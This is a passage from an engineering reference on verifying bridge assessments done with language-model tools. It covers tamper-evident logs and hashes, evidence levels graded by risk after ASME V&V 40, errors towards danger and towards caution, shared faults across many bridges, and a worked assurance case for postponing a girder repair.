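A second log, written by separate software, makes alterations much easier to detect. Dai and colleagues independently recorded the messages between the program and the language model. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. An engineering firm could do the same by sending all requests to the language model through its own server. The firm should also give the owner the hashes of its files on the day of approval, so that it can't change the files later without the owner being able to tell.

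Reading one log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 records and gave the altered and original versions to different readers. Of three AI models, the one that best distinguished the two versions flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human annotators, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

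An engineer who has to read hundreds of pages of tool calls will probably miss errors. Ordinary code should compare the logs and hashes, and list empty fields and any numbers that aren't linked to a run. The engineer can then concentrate on the failed runs, the checks and the changes people made, and trace the few values that decide the result back to their sources.

### Keeping the record for the life of the bridge

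A bridge can outlast the firm that assessed it, so the owner needs a complete copy of the record. The summary table, sources, input files, raw output, checks and approvals are worth keeping for as long as the bridge stands, because engineers can compare every later assessment with them. The owner could delete the full logs of prompts and tool calls once a new assessment has replaced the old one and the time limit for legal claims has passed. Recalculating the hashes every year or so would reveal any files that were corrupted in storage.

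Confidentiality is a reason to avoid unnecessary copies. A full log copies everything the language model read, which may include drawings that could help someone attack the bridge. The log can instead store a drawing's hash and its location in the owner's restricted archive. An auditor with access can then confirm that the archived file is the one the model read. Hashing doesn't hide short values such as corrosion depths, because anyone could hash every plausible value until one matched.

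Hashes also help when a supplier refuses to reveal its prompts. The supplier can give the bridge owner a hash of them on the day of the analysis. If a court later orders the supplier to disclose the prompts, the owner can use the hash to check that they are unchanged.

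## How much evidence does a given maintenance decision need?

Doing every check and keeping every record described so far could take weeks for one girder. That is worthwhile before heavy trucks return to a weak bridge, but not before sending an inspector three months early. The check categories in CG 300 depend mostly on the bridge's size and type, so an owner needs another way to match the evidence to the decision.

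### The approach of ASME V&V 40

ASME published V&V 40 in 2018 for computer simulations of medical devices. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, describe its steps:

1. State the question that the decision depends on.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the simulation contributes to the answer and what other evidence there is.
3. Rate the model risk. This combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
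4. Set goals for the checks that match this risk.
5. Do the checks, and judge whether the tests were close enough to the real use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the first three steps to AI in draft guidance for drug makers, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). In its first example, AI alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that may have a life-threatening side effect. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In its second example, AI checks how full each vial of a drug is. A mistake could also be serious, but the factory measures a sample from every batch as well. This lowers the AI's influence, so the risk is medium.

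In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) used one finite element model for two purposes. They allowed a 5% difference between simulation and test when the simulation was the only evidence that a plate with more holes was strong enough, and 10% when it supplemented physical tests.

Regulators have begun to extend the approach to AI, mostly for drugs. FDA's 2023 guidance on simulations of medical devices excludes standalone AI models, according to FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program*. The 2025 draft covers AI, but FDA still marked it "Not for implementation" in March 2026. International guidance on drug development has gone further. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) adapts concepts from V&V 40, lists AI among the methods it covers,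 and took effect in the EU in July.

Generative AI is at an earlier stage. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reported that FDA published a discussion paper in August on medical devices that use generative AI. ASME listed a machine learning standard, VVUQ 70, as in development in February 2025. None of these documents covers bridges.

The two ratings work well for bridges if the owner applies them to the whole language-model-driven analysis and not only to the finite element model. V&V 40 fits bridges less well in three ways. An owner has one bridge and can't load it to failure, while a device maker can test several identical plates until they bend. An owner also needs to rate the consequence of a wrong decision separately for each direction of error, but V&V 40 has a single rating. Finally, a regulator who isn't convinced can keep a new device off the market,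 whereas a bridge stays in use even if its owner sets aside a weak analysis. The owner therefore has to decide in advance what to do if the evidence falls short.

### Errors towards danger and towards caution

The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed in 2022. NTSB's *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse* lists three faults in the bridge's load rating: the treatment of lost steel in the legs, the factor for the legs' resistance to buckling, and the amount of asphalt, which was nearly twice as thick as the inspection reports indicated. According to the NTSB, a rating with the right values would have led the city to close the bridge. These mistakes were made by people, but they closely resemble the misread corrosion, wrong supports and missing asphalt in the girder example.

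Caution can also cause harm. London's Hammersmith Bridge closed completely in August 2020. About 12,000 pedestrians and 4,000 cyclists had used it each day, according to Highways Magazine, so the eleven months until it reopened to them prevented more than five million trips. In December 2020, reviewers hired by the government concluded that earlier risk assessments had been conservative (UK government, 2020). According to City AM's *Government report says Hammersmith Bridge may be safe to partially reopen*, the council's leader replied that specialist engineers had warned of catastrophic failure and that the government would not take legal responsibility for reopening the bridge. It reopened after more investigations and the introduction of a temperature control system, so it isn't clear how much of the closure was unnecessary.

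A weight limit can also do harm. If it sends 100,000 trucks a year on a detour that adds 15 kilometres, they drive 1.5 million extra kilometres a year, some of them over other old bridges.

A single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed weak girders from false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 girders are too weak, a system that calls every girder sound is right 95% of the time but misses all 50. A firm should therefore measure the two kinds of error separately. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of weak girders, the firm has to test it on 59 of them without a miss. A random sample would need about 1,180 girders to include that many, so it makes more sense to collect known weak girders from past assessments.

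The costs of the two errors also determine how certain the owner has to be. Let p be the chance that the girder is too weak, D the average cost of lifting the weight limit if it is, and U the cost of keeping the limit if it isn't. Lifting the limit makes sense only if pD is less than (1 − p)U, or

p < U / (U + D).

If D is 200 times U, p has to be below about 0.5%. This p includes the chance that the analysis is wrong, which a computed failure probability leaves out. In the earlier example of 1,000 analyses, two checkers who tended to miss the same errors let about ten serious errors through, while two independent checkers let four through. If each of those errors hides a weak girder, only the independent pair brings p below 0.5%.

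The formula can't replace a minimum level of safety, because no saving on detours justifies a bridge that is likely to kill someone.

### Four decisions and the evidence for each

The grading below applies ASME's approach to four bridge decisions. It is this reference's own application, and no existing standard contains it.

| Decision | Harm from an error towards danger | Harm from an error towards caution | Evidence needed |
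|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a list of bridges for inspection | A badly corroded bridge waits at the end of the list | Inspectors visit sound bridges first | Low |
| Bringing an inspection forward | Nobody goes early, and the damage grows until the normal inspection | A wasted visit | Lowest |
| Postponing a repair | The girder fails, or becomes too weak to repair | Money goes to a repair that could have waited | High |
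| Lifting a load restriction | Heavy trucks return at once to a weak bridge | The detours continue | Highest |

| Decision | Checks | Independence | If results disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a list | A reading test on each type of report, and inspections of some bridges from the bottom of the list | An engineer who didn't set up the system | Use the earlier of the two dates |
| Bringing an inspection forward | Someone compares the reason with the source document | None beyond that | Inspect |
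| Postponing a repair | Source values, loads, supports, a hand calculation, a second structural model, reliability and fatigue | A separate team that doesn't use the same language model | Repair on the original date |
| Lifting a restriction | All of the above, and a load test that can tell the plausible models apart | Another organisation | Keep the restriction |

Bringing an inspection forward needs the least evidence because even a weak warning can justify a visit. But if the warning suggests immediate danger, the owner should restrict traffic before anyone finishes checking it. Treating the absence of a warning as a sign that the bridge is sound needs much more evidence.

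Ordering a list of bridges for inspection needs somewhat more evidence, because moving one bridge up moves others down. A low standard of evidence is enough only if every bridge is still inspected within the required interval. If an owner used the list to skip inspections, the analysis would be the main reason for leaving a bridge unexamined, and the owner should have evidence closer to what postponing a repair requires.

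Postponing a repair and lifting a weight restriction both expose people to more risk than doing the repair on time or keeping the restriction. Lifting a restriction carries the most risk because the load rises on the first day, while a postponed repair usually leaves some time to notice that the girder is getting worse. An owner can reduce the risk by lifting a restriction in steps, for example from 19 to 23 tonnes, and measuring the bridge's response before raising the limit again.

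If the evidence falls short, FDA's draft gives five options, all of which make sense for a bridge. The owner can add other evidence, such as thickness readings, make the checks stricter, control the risk with a measure such as a temporary weight limit, change the method, or stop using the analysis for this decision.

### What to do when results disagree

Two results disagree if they lead to different decisions, or if they differ by more than a tolerance that the team set beforehand. The second condition matters because a large difference usually means that one of the models contains an error, even if both happen to pass the girder. The team can then proceed as follows:

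1. Apply the last column of the table straight away, while the investigation continues.
2. Compare the values that each side took from the documents, then the loads and supports, and only then the methods. The first comparison takes minutes.
3. Settle each difference with a document or a measurement.
4. If nobody can explain the disagreement by a date set in advance, use the more pessimistic result.

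Averaging the results is dangerous because it can set the weight limit too high. The corroded girder's correct rating factor is 0.63, but misreading the corrosion and leaving out the asphalt gave 1.04. The average of the two gives a weight limit of 31 tonnes, when the correct limit is 19.

The team also has to decide which criterion counts if two conflict. Park and Lee's simulation of a bone plate was within 5% of the tests for all five outputs, but two of the differences were larger than the measured uncertainties could explain. They accepted the model because it met the 5% limit, although they had described the uncertainty test as the final criterion. That may be reasonable for a bone plate, but a bridge owner who can choose the criterion after seeing the results will usually find one that the girder passes.

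If a calculation is inconsistent with visible damage, as it was before the Florida footbridge collapsed, the owner should act on the damage first.

### One faulty system, many bridges

Shared mistakes have happened before. Gusset plates, which join the members of a steel truss, failed in the Minneapolis bridge collapse of August 2007. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the NTSB found that American transport officials generally left these plates out of load ratings. The same omission could therefore affect many truss bridges.

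A language model can spread a mistake in a similar way but much faster. Suppose an owner uses one system on 500 bridges. If each analysis has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, the owner can expect about five wrong analyses, and the chance of more than 15 is below one in 10,000. If the system instead has a 1% chance of a fault that makes every analysis wrong, the average is still five, but either none or all 500 analyses are wrong.

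The owner should rate the consequence of an error across all its bridges. Putting one bridge too low on an inspection list does little harm, but putting every bridge with a certain type of corrosion at the bottom could leave dozens of weak girders waiting for inspection.

A random sample may miss a fault that affects only a few bridges. If the system misreads the reports of one inspection firm that covers ten of the 500 bridges, a random sample of 59 has about a 28% chance of including none of those ten. The sample should include bridges from every firm, report form and structural type.

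The owner can also limit the damage from errors in a new version by using it on 20 bridges first and comparing its results with the old version's. A sudden change in the totals is another warning. If the share of girders flagged for action falls from 8% to 2% after an update, the steel has not improved, so the owner should stop using the new version until someone finds the reason for the drop.

### An assurance case for postponing a repair

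An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about fitness for use to its supporting evidence and states what could defeat the claim. Hammersmith Bridge had something similar in its "Case for the Continued Safe Operation". According to Hammersmith & Fulham Council, a board for the case advised the council on safety and recommended reopening the bridge.

The case below uses a 20-metre girder like the one in the earlier examples. The numbers are illustrative, and a real rating would also include the code's safety factors. The lower flange has lost 5 mm, and a weight limit caps the heaviest truck load on the girder at 250 kN. The owner had planned to repair the flange this year but now wants to wait two years.

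| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The girder can safely carry the permitted traffic for another 24 months without the repair |
| Context | Heaviest truck load 250 kN at mid-span; the new asphalt is in place; the owner requires a rating factor of at least 1.2 |
| Argument | Capacity is 2,300 kN·m, the dead load takes 650 and the truck 1,250, so the rating factor is (2,300 − 650)/1,250 = 1.32. Rust at 0.2 mm a year would lower it to 1.30 in two years. Separate checks cover shear, buckling and fatigue |
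| Evidence | Closely spaced thickness readings; asphalt thickness measured on site; drawing and site visit for the bearings; hand calculation; separate team's model; close inspection that found no cracks |
| Possible defeaters | Deeper rust between the readings; overweight trucks; faster corrosion from a leaking joint; a mistake shared by both teams |
| Approval lapses | After 24 months, or earlier if the loss reaches 7 mm, a crack appears, the road gets new asphalt, the weight limit changes, or someone finds a relevant fault in the software |

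The 7 mm limit comes from the same calculation. The rating factor falls to 1.2 at a loss of about 7.4 mm, so the limit leaves a small margin for measurement error.

Now suppose the 5 mm comes from a single thickness reading. Corroded flanges are uneven, so the engineer can't rule out a loss of 9 mm elsewhere near mid-span. At 9 mm, the capacity would be about 2,050 kN·m and the rating factor 1.12. The calculation for 5 mm is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim, so the owner should carry out the repair this year.

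The missing readings don't prove that the girder is too weak. An inspector with an ultrasonic gauge could probably find out in a day whether it is, for much less than the cost of an unnecessary repair. Alternatively, the owner could lower the heaviest permitted truck load by about 7%, from 250 to 233 kN. The rating factor would then be at least 1.2 even with a loss of 9 mm.

The list of defeaters is the most useful part of the case because it makes the team look for reasons the claim might be false, but it is also the easiest part to fill with harmless entries. Someone outside the team should add to it, preferably an inspector who knows the bridge. A language model can also suggest defeaters, since a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes.

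### Monitoring after the decision

Monitoring is useful only if it can detect the change that would end the approval. Deflection is a poor choice for this girder. If the flange rusts evenly along its length, a 100 kN truck deflects the girder by 17.3 mm when the flange has lost 5 mm of thickness and by 18.1 mm when it has lost 7.4 mm. A slightly stiffer bearing could hide that 0.8 mm difference. Thickness readings at marked points measure the loss directly. Weigh-in-motion data can show whether trucks obey the weight limit.

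On the day of the decision, the owner should record the readings expected in future. In the case above, the expected loss after one year is 5.2 mm. If the gauge shows 6.2 mm, the loss is still below the 7 mm limit, but the steel is corroding at 1.2 mm a year instead of 0.2, and at that rate the loss would reach 7.4 mm by the end of the second year. The inspector should repeat the reading, and if it is right, the owner should bring the repair forward.

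Someone with the authority to restrict traffic on the bridge also has to receive the readings. A missing reading should count as a warning. Monitoring can't make up for weak evidence about sudden failures, such as buckling, because there may be no time to act on a warning.

### Does the checking use up the time saved?

A language model may save little time if engineers have to check so much of its work. There seem to be no published measurements of the total time a bridge assessment takes with and without a language model, including the checks. The available figures cover only the computer's part of the work.

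A rough calculation suggests that the objection is partly right. Suppose an engineer needs five days to analyse a girder, and a separate team needs another five to check the analysis. If a language model cuts the first analysis to half a day but its work needs a day of extra checks, the total falls from 10 days to 6.5. Five of those days are for the separate team's check, which the owner should require for this decision with or without a language model.

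The firm also has to test the system before using it. By the earlier estimate, preparing 300 reference answers takes 150 working days. If each analysis saves 3.5 days, the firm recovers that time after 43 analyses. An owner with hundreds of similar girder bridges would reach 43 analyses quickly, but an owner with ten bridges never would, unless several owners shared the test cases.

Many checks, such as solver benchmarks, unit checks and code rules, can be reused for every bridge within the range they cover. Park and Lee did their checks once, at the level the riskier use required, and relied on them for both uses. They also limited their conclusions to one family of plates under one type of loading, and a firm has to set similar limits. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) gives a worked example of V&V 40 for fatigue testing of part of a knee implant. A similar example for a corroded girder would save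 each owner from starting from scratch.

Computers can compare source values, loads, files and logs at almost no cost. An engineer still has to inspect bearings and decide whether a load is missing, and those checks will take nearly as long as they do now.

For a unique bridge and a high-risk decision, the objection is mostly correct, because there is little to reuse and the independent analysis takes as long as before. A language model may still improve the result, for example by trying more combinations of damage and bearing stiffness than an engineer has time for. The cost of checking is also small compared with what is at stake on such a bridge. Hammersmith & Fulham Council (2025), for example, reports spending £48 million since August 2020 on restoring Hammersmith Bridge and keeping it safe.
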